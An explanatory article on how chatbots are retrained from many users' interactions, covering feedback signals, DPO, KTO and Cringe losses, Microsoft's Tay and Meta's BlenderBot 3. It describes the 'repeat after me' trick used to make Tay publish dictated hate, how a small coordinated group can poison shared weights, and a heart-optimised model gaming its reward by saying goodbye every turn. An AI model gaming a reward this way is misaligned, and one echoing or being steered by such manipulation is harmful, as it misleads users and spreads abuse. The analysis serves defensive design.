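# Training one shared AI model on many users' interactions, and what deployed systems have shown

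## How many users' interactions become changes to one model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A company that runs a chatbot normally uses one set of weights, the shared weights, to answer all its users. Pooled learning means changing the shared weights using data or updates from many users. The changes affect every user, including those who contributed nothing, so one person's thumbs-down can slightly alter the answer a stranger gets a month later.

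In each training step, software runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates how to change each weight slightly to improve the result, and makes those changes. Developers periodically save the weights as a checkpoint, a version they can test, release or restore. Answering users does not by itself change the weights.

### What stays with one user

Much of what looks to a user like learning doesn't change the model's weights. A chatbot receives the conversation so far as its input, called the context, so a correction affects its answers only until the conversation ends. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. With the complaint in its context, the same model can often fix the answer.

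A product can carry information from one conversation to the next by keeping notes about a user and inserting them into later conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model summarised each user's past chats into a short description of that person's tastes, which was then added to new requests. But the space for notes in a model's context is limited. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), models collected written lessons from playing text-based games. Success rates rose as the lessons accumulated, then levelled off as they filled the context. Training the lessons into the weights improved performance further.

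Training can also change weights for one person only. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) kept a small base model frozen and, every night, trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on one simulated user's reactions. Whatever that user taught, right or wrong, stayed in that adapter.

Complaints don't come labeled with which of these places they belong in. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and afterwards says it should be vegan. That is useful to remember about the user, but it doesn't mean that everyone who asks for a pasta recipe wants a vegan one. In the study, a model sorted complaints from real conversations and judged that only 47.9% held for all future users asking the same question. A human reviewer accepted 86% of a sample of its verdicts.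 Training a shared model on complaints that don't hold for everyone would teach it to apply one user's preferences to other users.

### Why developers want real interactions

The usual alternative is to pay annotators to write and judge answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) describe how OpenAI did this with 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Even there, most of the prompts came from customers. Models trained instead on two public collections of language tasks did badly on those customers' requests. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73% of the time, but preferred the other two models to that baseline only 27% and 30% of the time. Xu, Ju and colleagues (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023) make the same point about chat, where crowdworkers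 may pick different topics from real users, and argue that there is hardly a substitute for deploying the system and seeing what people do with it.

Jin and colleagues note that collecting more annotated data takes a larger labelling budget. User reactions, however, accumulate as people use the system. Users are also hard to simulate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can simulate the computer its coding model works on far more easily than the person directing the model.

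It is less clear whether users' remarks make a model better. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model use the content of users' complaints to rewrite the answers that had drawn them, then used the rewrites for training. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the way researchers measure such gains. In the real conversations they studied, a small model fixed the problem in 53% of cases when it saw the complaint and 26% when it did not; for a larger model the figures were 89% and 70%. Yet in cases where the larger model fixed the problem only when it saw the complaint, an AI judge comparing its two answers preferred the one that fixed the problem just 34% of the time.

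That result is a reason to be wary of AI judges, but it supports training on feedback less strongly than it appears to. An answer counted as "fixed" if it addressed the complaint, and only one of the two versions had access to the complaint. On real conversations, human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated check. The experiment also revised individual answers without retraining a model.

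### From a conversation to a new checkpoint

Pooled learning runs as a loop. The developer serves a checkpoint, records what users do with it, turns the records into a training signal, filters them, updates the weights, tests the new checkpoint and releases it. Users' interactions with the new checkpoint then provide the next round's records.

User feedback can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a judgement the developer infers from behaviour, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing a request, complaining or leaving. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop at Meta built on the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. The paper calls this signal implicit, but it is explicit by the definition above because users choose to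 give it. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. Meta chose the signal partly because it correlated with users coming back. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, though this may be because people who enjoy chatbots tend to do both.

Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than explicit feedback, and it is more often complaint than praise. Jin and colleagues used a model to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages were new attempts at a request that included some feedback on the previous answer, and 1.25% were praise. Developers also like implicit feedback because asking for ratings interrupts people, as Liu and colleagues point out.

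Praise is harder to interpret. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, the simulated customer could not see whether the assistant had completed the task. Of the attempts the system accepted as good examples to learn from, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. The system had interpreted the customer's reaction correctly, but the customer didn't know the task had failed. Praise can also be a bad training signal when users know what the model did. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for going along with requests it should have refused.

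Developers have to deal with some of this by filtering the data. Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information and near-duplicate prompts. Han and colleagues tried removing cases where users had not given a heart to a proper refusal, but saw only marginal improvement. They left the data mostly unchanged and relied on a separate safety score later in training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several layers of testing: automated evaluations, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety checks, and finally a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get different versions and the company compares their ratings and usage. If a release turns out badly, the developer can roll it back to an earlier checkpoint.

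Deployed systems vary widely in how often they update the model. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which is periodic retraining. Cursor ships a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each update at this faster pace is still a separate, tested checkpoint, and the weights do not change while a user types, although people call the process continuous.

Speed helps keep the training data on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Users' reactions to an older version include complaints about mistakes the current one no longer makes, and none about its new mistakes. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make an already noisy process harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Dong and colleagues found in their games that on-policy training also did less damage to unrelated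 skills.

Models can also learn from conversations in which other models wrote the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on about 14,000 logged conversations with older OpenAI models. Their method compares the probability a model gives each token of the logged answer with and without the user's next message in view, then adjusts the weights to move the probabilities without the message towards those with it. One model with 8 billion weights went from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answer quality. A smaller one gained 8 points on that test but lost about one point on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts.

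### The training methods

The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce text that the developer supplies. The text can be an expert's model answer, an earlier output that a user accepted, or what users themselves wrote. Training on users' own messages suits small talk between equals, but Xu and colleagues observe that it makes no sense where people give a chatbot instructions, since nobody wants to get instructions back. A model trained this way also copies whatever users say, the danger that people associate with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

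In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People can't rate every answer written during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a response. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to give each answer a number so that the gap between two answers' numbers predicts which one people would prefer. A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% of raters would pick the higher-scoring answer. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model keeps the model from learning to write gibberish that scores well.

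Meta trained a reward model on a million examples from production to estimate the probability that a message will get a heart. During reinforcement learning, Meta combined this score with scores for helpfulness and safety, using weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. In a live test, Han and colleagues found that a heart weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, while helpfulness scores fell further at the higher weight.

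Preference methods skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, DPO, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. It makes the largest corrections where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Users can supply pairs by choosing between two answers shown side by side. Jin and colleagues made pairs from complaints, pairing the original answer with a rewritten one.

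But most users never see two answers, and a thumbs-down doesn't show what would have been better. KTO, named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, uses single answers marked good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argue that such labels are more abundant than pairs, and cheaper and faster to collect. The method compares each answer with a reference point, roughly how far the model has drifted from its starting point, so a blunt change that makes everything different brings no benefit in training. It also works with lopsided data. With one small model, they discarded up to 90% of the good examples and still beat DPO.

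DPO and KTO can also settle disagreements between raters differently. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. A model trained with DPO can still favour B if the starting model was more than about 58 times likelier to write B than A, assuming a typical setting (0.1) for how strongly DPO ties the trained model to the starting one. KTO at its default setting shifts the odds towards A. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

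### The shared update as a weighted sum

Under all these methods the pooling itself happens in the training step. In its plainest form, as Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, write it, the step averages the changes that the individual examples call for. Grouping the examples by user gives

new weights = old weights + η × (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ)

where d₁ is the change that would best fit the first user's examples, a₁ is that user's share of the data, and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. Federated averaging, which combines models computed on users' own devices, applies the same shares in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Real training software rescales the steps in various ways, so this is an approximation. With a reward model, the sum over users changes the reward model's weights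 first, and reaches the chatbot only through the scores.

How much of the training data comes from each user or type of message is a policy choice, even when nobody treats it as one. Without adjustment, heavy users contribute more. Ouyang and colleagues capped each person's share by allowing at most 200 prompts per user ID. Meta instead increased the share of messages with a heart, from about 0.1% of messages to 10% of the training examples. A message with a heart therefore counted roughly a hundred times as much, relative to one without, as it would have in the raw traffic.

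How the d's add up matters even more. Suppose 1,000 users have equal shares, and 950 of them have unrelated concerns, so that each pushes a given weight up or down by one unit at random. Most of these pushes cancel, typically leaving a remainder of about 31 units, the square root of 950. If the other 50 users all push the weight up, they add 50 units, which is more than everyone else's usual remainder, though they are only 5% of the pool. After 100 such steps, with the random pushes drawn anew each time, the 50 users have added 5,000 units, while the remainder from the other 950 is typically about 310.

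*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) explains that the size of the summed change grows in proportion to the number of contributions if they agree, but only to the square root of that number if they are unrelated. Some of the evidence comes from a network trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits with some of the labels shuffled. The network learned the correctly labelled images faster because the changes they produced reinforced one another. It eventually memorised the wrong labels too, so cancellation slows the learning of stray lessons but doesn't prevent it.

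When a company has many users, honest people who want the same thing, such as code that runs, get it quickly, but a coordinated group also needs a smaller share of the pool to change the model. If the other users' pushes are as random as coin tosses, they mostly cancel, and about 32 users in 1,000 can match what remains. In a pool of a million, about 1,000 users can, or a tenth of a percent. The group loses if the other users oppose it even slightly on the same point. For example, if 50 users in a pool of 1,000 each push for a change by one unit and the other 950 each push against it by a tenth of a unit, the opposition adds up to 95 units. There is no such opposition on a subject that most users never bring up.

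## Microsoft's Tay and the risk of copying what users say

Before working out how to score users' reactions, a developer has to decide whether the system may repeat what users type to other people. Some chatbots are designed to do this. SimSimi, a Korean chatbot that dates from 2002, lets its users teach it replies. Microsoft used SimSimi as a benchmark for the first version of XiaoIce, the chatbot it launched in China in May 2014 (Zhou, Li and colleagues, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, 2018). XiaoIce was the model for Tay.

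### How XiaoIce reuses conversations

XiaoIce draws on a database of messages paired with the replies that followed them. The first pairs came from social networks, forums and news comments. After the launch Microsoft added XiaoIce's own conversations with users, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. When a user writes something, the software looks up as many as 400 stored replies to similar messages. A ranking model scores them, along with candidates from other sources, and the software picks at random among those that score well enough. By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its past conversations. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of these were lines users had written and how many were lines XiaoIce had produced.

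The developers also used the pairs to train a neural network that writes new replies. Leaving out some extra inputs that describe the user and XiaoIce's character, training adjusts the network's weights to raise

(1/M) × [log p(r₁ | m₁) + log p(r₂ | m₂) + … + log p(r_M | m_M)]

where M is the number of pairs and p(r₁ | m₁) is the probability that the network gives to the first stored reply after the first stored message. This is plain imitation, and nothing in the score depends on whether a reply was true or decent. If 2% of the people in the data answered some question with an insult, the network that fits the data best will answer it with an insult about 2% of the time.

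Developers therefore have to remove anything unwanted from the data beforehand. XiaoIce's developers kept only pairs whose replies suited the chatbot's character, and removed those with personal information or inappropriate content. The database and the network can both repeat one person's words to a stranger, but only the network does so through shared weights. Developers can delete a bad line from a database, but if it has shaped the weights, they have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

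### Sixteen hours on Twitter

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that about 40 million people were using the chatbot XiaoIce, and that Microsoft wanted to know whether a chatbot like it would appeal as much in a very different culture. Its first attempt to find out was Tay, which it released on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe for Americans aged 18 to 24. Langley's *We played 'Would You Rather' with Tay, Microsoft's AI chat bot* quotes Microsoft as saying that it built Tay using public data, AI, and text from a staff that included improvisational comedians.

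The most detailed timeline of what followed comes from Russell Thomas's blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 on launch day, users of the politics board on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation, started a thread about Tay. They abused the bot more or less at random for several hours, without much success. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

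Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets, but soon gave up and took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute. Lee apologised on 25 March and said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck telling people several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft then took it offline again.

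### Three ways for a user's words to come back

Accounts of Tay often merge three problems that need different fixes. The bot could repeat text on command, produce an offensive reply because of what the same user had just written, or pick something up from one user and later say it to another. Removing the repeat command fixes only the first problem, and restoring an earlier checkpoint helps only if the weights have changed.

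There is very good evidence that Tay echoed its users. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported, after a search through Tay's tweets, that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay. Tay first replied that it was not one to comment on such issues, but it made the remark when the user switched to "repeat after me". Users also sent Tay a picture of Hitler to exploit a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and posted a message of its own over it.

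Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether "repeat after me" was a fixed rule or something the model had picked up from data. Thomas guessed that it was a rule left over from development, since ordinary chat software doesn't need to obey orders. Langley noticed that the word "rather" set off a game of "Would you rather?", which fits this guess because it shows that particular words triggered some of Tay's behaviours. A single user can trigger this kind of echo, which requires neither training nor data pooled from other users.

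Replies shaped by the current conversation are harder to identify afterwards. In an example from Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a user told Tay that Jews "prolly" did 9/11, adding "I don't really know but it seems likely." Tay soon tweeted the same claim without the doubt. If Tay was replying to the same user, a model with frozen weights could have produced that tweet by agreeing with the user's message. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay repeated people's statements back to them to engage them.

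Tay's inconsistency also suggests that its replies depended on who was asking and how, more than on a newly absorbed ideology. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also tweeted "i love feminism now". Tay also kept details about each user, such as a nickname, favourite food and relationship status. In the version of its slogan that Langley quotes, Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more you chatted with it and that the experience would become more personal "for you". Some of the learning that Microsoft advertised may therefore have consisted of storing details about individual users.

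The best evidence for the third mechanism, in which Tay learned material from some users and repeated it to others, is its offensive replies to innocent questions. In the most famous case, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) presents this reply as proof that Tay had internalised what trolls taught it. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* gives another case, in which someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that it was made up.

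These replies show that Tay wasn't only echoing users, but not where its words came from. Thomas read the Gervais tweet as a typical mistake of software that assembles sentences from a large body of text, and suggested that a question about Christianity might have produced the same sentence with Jesus in it. In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Smerity argued that Tay was toxic before its public release. One of its admired witty replies duplicated a response that was already a month old. Smerity thought many of the offensive replies had similar origins, and that Tay may not have learned anything online. But one duplicated joke is weak evidence about the offensive tweets, and Smerity was also guessing at how Tay worked.

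### Whether Tay "learned to be racist"

The usual lesson is that Tay learned racism from Twitter. The BBC's *Tay* took Microsoft's apology to mean that Tay's views were "a result of nurture, not nature". Future of Life Institute (2016) wrote that Tay at first repeated what trolls said and soon "learned" to say such things without prompting.

Microsoft encouraged this reading. In a statement quoted by Snopes (2016), it said that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and reflected the interactions people were having with it. In another statement, in WGBH (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting" skills, which sounds more like the echo or the photo captions than like training. In his apology, Lee blamed a coordinated attack that exploited "a vulnerability", but he did not identify it.

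XiaoIce stored conversations and reused them, which makes it plausible that Tay learned from its users. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Dennis Mortensen, who ran a company that made a scheduling assistant, suggested that Tay probably added users' exact conversations to a live collection of text. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine. Nobody has verified the comment, but if both were right, trolls' words could have reached other users within minutes without any change to the model's weights.

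Later references treat it as settled that Tay learned from its users. Microsoft helped develop the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its *Case Studies Page* lists Tay as a case of poisoned training data. The entry's only source is Lee's apology, which doesn't mention any change to Tay's training data or weights. A later version of the entry, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, adds that "repeat after me" skewed Tay's dataset and that Tay then repeated the language to innocent users. Neither version traces any of Tay's tweets to the people who supposedly taught Tay.

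The first version of Thomas's post similarly claimed that text users inserted through "repeat after me" became available for Tay to reuse and remix. Later the same day Thomas looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim. Many of the screenshots that seemed to show unprompted abuse came from the trolls themselves, who could leave out the message that had prompted it.

Thomas also quotes a hobbyist whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after activation. The owner found in the logs that one particularly vitriolic person was the source of the bot's hostility to Asians. Months later, the bot was much less racist but still had occasional relapses. This is only an anecdote from an online forum, but it links one user's messages to what the bot later said to others, and that link is missing for Tay.

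Outsiders can no longer establish that link for Tay because Microsoft deleted the offensive tweets, and many survive only as screenshots. When Heinz looked for the tweets for research in *TayTweets Dataset?*, another list member could offer only Internet Archive snapshots that begin on 24 March, the day after the launch, and lack much of the metadata. Microsoft has never said publicly what the exact vulnerability was, how Tay learned, or whether any weights changed during those 16 hours. When BuzzFeed News asked before the launch how the bot improved with use, Kati London, who led Tay's development, replied that this was "part of the special sauce".

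The claim that Tay learned to be racist is unproven, and it is probably wrong for many of the worst tweets, which users had dictated. Tay may also have done some learning across users, but it is weak evidence for the popular idea that a day of abuse is enough to corrupt a model's weights.

### What Microsoft had tested

Lee wrote that before the launch, Microsoft's team had built in "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, stress-tested Tay under various conditions and prepared for many types of abuse. Some of Tay's replies showed signs of this filtering. It gave safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014, and it rejected Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Lee called the failure a "critical oversight for this specific attack".

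Lee gave no numbers for the user studies and did not indicate that Microsoft had paid people to attack the bot as hard as they could. Friendly testers can easily miss this kind of weakness, because somebody who plays the repeating game in good faith gets a harmless sentence back and has no reason to report a fault. Alex Kantrowitz of BuzzFeed News spent the week before the launch chatting with Tay and found it entertaining, sometimes nonsensical, and bad at following who was speaking in a group.

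A small user study can also miss hostile users whom a public launch is likely to reach. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try to make the bot repeat a slur. A study with 200 people has about a 2% chance of including such a user, while a launch that reaches 50,000 people has a better than 99% chance. On the open internet, the first person to find the trick can also tell everyone else, as happened on 4chan within five minutes. An average score from a user study is a poor measure of this weakness, because the damage depends on the most hostile user and on how quickly others hear about the trick.

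Microsoft's experience in China probably made matters worse by making the company more confident. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and had never seen anything like what happened with Tay. But those releases had not tested what an organised group of English-speaking trolls would do with a bot that replied in public.

### Design lessons

The best-supported lesson is that a system should check everything it is about to say in the same way, whether the words come from its own model, a database or the user. Tay declined to make an antisemitic remark in its own words but then published one that a user had dictated. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert quoted in Fortune, said that Microsoft could have blocked a list of terms, narrowed the range of replies or had people moderate Tay by hand for the first few days. He acknowledged that moderation by hand would have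 made the bot much slower than its 100 tweets a minute. Smerity thought a word filter would have caught most of the worst cases, though the bot would still have said something insulting.

However Tay used its conversations, it is unwise to let a system reuse users' messages in its replies to others without screening them. XiaoIce shows that a company can reuse conversations on a huge scale if it screens them first, although the only account of how well the screening worked comes from Microsoft. A developer can also avoid imitating users and use their messages only as implicit feedback. Meta faced the choice between imitation and feedback again with BlenderBot 3, its public research chatbot. Using messages only as feedback stops the model from learning to imitate trolls, but trolls can still give false feedback about which answers are good.

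Microsoft was more careful with Tay's successor, Zo. By December 2016, the company had released it on only one messaging app (Fortune, 2016). Zo also refused to discuss politics and religion, and if a user kept pressing, it would leave the conversation with a line such as "im better than u bye". As a result, it avoided ordinary questions about religion as well as abusive ones. Zo stayed on social networks until 2019.

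To tell the three mechanisms apart, a developer also needs to record the message that prompted each reply, the checkpoint that produced it, and the conversations used to train that checkpoint or stored in any database it draws on. The team can then replay an offensive exchange on the launch version. If the reply is the same, returning to that version will not help.

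## Meta's BlenderBot 3 and learning from users' ratings

On 5 August 2022, Meta opened a website where adults in the United States could chat with BlenderBot 3 and rate each of its messages. The chatbot ran on a language model with 175 billion weights, searched the internet and kept notes about the people it talked to. In June 2023, the same research group published a paper on BlenderBot 3x, a version retrained on those users' conversations and ratings. Newer chatbots have overtaken both, but the group released the data and the results of many training runs, so outsiders can study how it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to change the model's weights.

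Meta's press release, *BlenderBot 3*, describes a chatbot that "improves through conversation", but Meta retrained it periodically. Meta AI's research post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), describes a cycle of collecting feedback, improving the model and redeploying it. The experiments used data from 5 August to 17 November 2022, and the paper appeared about seven months later. Three years after the launch, Jin and colleagues still trained on a fixed set of conversations and left a continually updating model for future work.

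BlenderBot 3's offensive replies caused controversy in its first weekend. Joelle Pineau, head of Meta's fundamental AI research, said the replies were painful to see but that public demos were important for building robust systems (Fortune, 2022). Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online and continued to collect data, whereas Microsoft had withdrawn Tay after 16 hours.

### What users supplied

By the time of the paper, users had shared over 353,000 conversations containing about 6.2 million messages and given more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. The experiments used the first 227,637 conversations. Only 31% of the users in this set rated anything. They gave about 2% of the bot's messages a thumbs-up and about 2% a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, users could pick a reason, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical", or type an explanation. Xu and colleagues used the ratings and the selected reasons but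 not the typed explanations.

In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 people use the chatbot and then interviewed them to learn why ratings are so rare. Participants said they were willing to help research by giving feedback, rating their willingness about 4 out of 5 on average. But rating a message meant breaking off the conversation to think about something else, and one participant said they wouldn't evaluate a chat until it was over. The interface also affected what people thought of the bot. Half the participants saw a simple drawn face next to the chat, and on average they gave the bot better marks on all but one question, although most said the face made no difference. A developer who compares ratings of two models therefore has to keep the interface the same.

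Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of BlenderBot 3's users as adversarial, which corresponds to 26% of conversations. They called a conversation adversarial if the bot's safety classifier, a model that detects offensive text, had flagged more than 5% of its messages. They describe this cut-off as relatively arbitrary. A cut-off of 2% would make 42% of conversations adversarial, and a cut-off of 1% would make 47% adversarial.

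Publicity affected the share too. The users the group recruited through a small advertisement before the launch were much less hostile. After the press coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive.

The group also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages, with three people judging each one and the majority deciding. The crowdworkers rated 83% of the bot's messages good but only 66% of the users' messages. In adversarial conversations, they rated only 46% of users' messages good. They found 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, compared with 1.1% of the bot's.

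### How far the ratings could be trusted

Crowdworkers then judged 89.7% of the messages that users had liked to be good, compared with 82.5% of the messages that nobody had rated. A thumbs-up is fairly weak evidence that a message is good, since it raises the odds only from about 4.7:1 to about 8.7:1.

Complaints were more informative. Crowdworkers rated as good only 38.4% of the messages that users had marked off topic, 45.8% of those marked inappropriate and 53.2% of those marked nonsensical. An "inappropriate" flag lowered the odds that a message was good by a factor of more than five, but a developer who treated every such flag as correct would still teach the model to avoid many replies that crowdworkers considered good. Some of these flags may have been careless or malicious. People also disagree about what makes a good reply, and a crowdworker reading someone else's conversation may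 not see what upset the user.

A thumbs-up was an even weaker sign of a good message in adversarial conversations. Crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the liked messages and 76.6% of the unrated ones, a gap of about 4 points, compared with about 7 points in ordinary conversations. Xu and colleagues still think much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine.

A message that no user flagged may still have been inappropriate. If 1.1% of the bot's messages were inappropriate, as the crowdworkers' verdicts suggest, the experimental data contained about 30,000 of them. Users flagged only 2,272 messages as inappropriate, so they caught at most about one in thirteen. At the launch, Meta reported that only 0.16% of responses had been "flagged as rude or inappropriate", but that figure reflects how often users flag messages more than how often the bot was rude.

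Ratings also depend on when people give them. On Meta AI, a later Meta chatbot, users often left a heart at the end of a chat, and Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. When they optimized a model heavily for hearts, the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye in every turn.

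### Building the reward model

Because so few messages had ratings, the group trained a reward model, a network with 400 million weights, to label the rest good or bad. The training data were 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users and 22,928 judgements from crowdworkers, who had rated both sides of the conversation. In some versions, the group removed users whose ratings too often contradicted a model's predictions before training the reward model.

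Xu and colleagues tested the resulting versions on messages where all three crowdworkers had agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. Guessing would give a score of 50%. They also measured how well each version told safe messages from unsafe ones.

| Training data | Accuracy on good or bad | Accuracy on safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, filtered | 82.0% | 79.7% |
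| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, users' ratings and public safety data | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Filtering users' ratings helped a little, but much less than paying for labels. Once the group had all the paid labels, adding users' ratings gained only 0.4 points and made the model worse at recognising unsafe messages. The group chose the version in the last row for most of its later experiments, accepting slightly lower overall accuracy for much better accuracy on safety.

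In a further test, a model trained on 1,931 paid labels scored 82.5%, beating one trained on about 80,000 user ratings. By that measure, one paid label was more useful than 40 user ratings. But the comparison favours the paid labels, because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test. The test measured how well each model predicted crowdworkers' judgements, and a model trained on user ratings might still be better at predicting what users like. The paid labels also depended on real users, because the crowdworkers were judging conversations from the public demo.

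Meta later relied mainly on paid labels in a much larger product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' choices between replies. The developers also trained models to predict users' reactions, but found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They ended up using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting only for selecting examples for the model to imitate.

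### Lowering the probability of bad replies

A model can learn by imitation only from good replies. To train on bad ones, the group used the Cringe loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues introduced in *The CRINGE Loss* (2022). A loss is a number that training is designed to reduce.

At each position in a reply, a language model gives every possible token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. For each token of a bad reply, the method needs something better to compare it with, but nobody has said what the right token would have been. It therefore picks an alternative at random from the tokens that the model itself scores highest, favouring those with higher scores and leaving out the bad one. The loss for that position is

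loss = log(1 + e^(b − a))

where b is the bad token's score and a is the alternative's score. Reducing this loss lowers b and raises a. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe and the bot's reply starts with "My car". At the first position, the method might compare "My" with "Try".

If "My" scores 2 points more than "Try", the loss is 2.13, and the pressure to change each score is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. If "My" scores 2 points less, the loss is 0.13 and the pressure is 0.12. The method therefore concentrates on bad tokens that the model is still likely to write. The total loss is the ordinary imitation loss on good replies plus a multiple, chosen by the developer, of the Cringe loss on bad ones.

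This method penalises every token in a bad reply, including harmless words, and the alternative it favours may be no better. Adolphs and colleagues reduce the problem by repeating the process. The trained model writes new replies, a classifier or a person labels them, and the model trains again with these added to the data. This gives the model a chance to learn from its remaining mistakes.

### Which data helped

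The group compared ways of using the data on a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion weights. It measured the reward model's score for each version's new replies and their word overlap with replies supplied by members of the research lab. All versions below the first row also trained on extra public dialogue data, which on its own slightly lowered both scores.

| Data from the public demo | Reward model score | Word overlap |
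|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Users' messages, to imitate | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All the bot's messages, to imitate | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Bot's messages with users' own ratings | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Bot's messages, labelled by a reward model trained only on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Only the good messages, as labelled by the main reward model | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Good and bad messages, as labelled by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
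| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Training the chatbot to copy its users made it worse on both measures, which isn't surprising, since crowdworkers had judged a third of the users' messages bad. Training it directly on users' ratings improved one measure only slightly and worsened the other. The ratings were much more useful for training a reward model to label the rest of the bot's messages, because this gave the chatbot far more examples to learn from.

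How much the paid labels and bad replies helped depends on the measure. By the reward model's score, users' ratings alone produced most of the improvement (89.5% against 90.4%), and learning from bad replies as well as good ones added almost nothing. By word overlap, both the paid labels and the bad replies made a clear difference.

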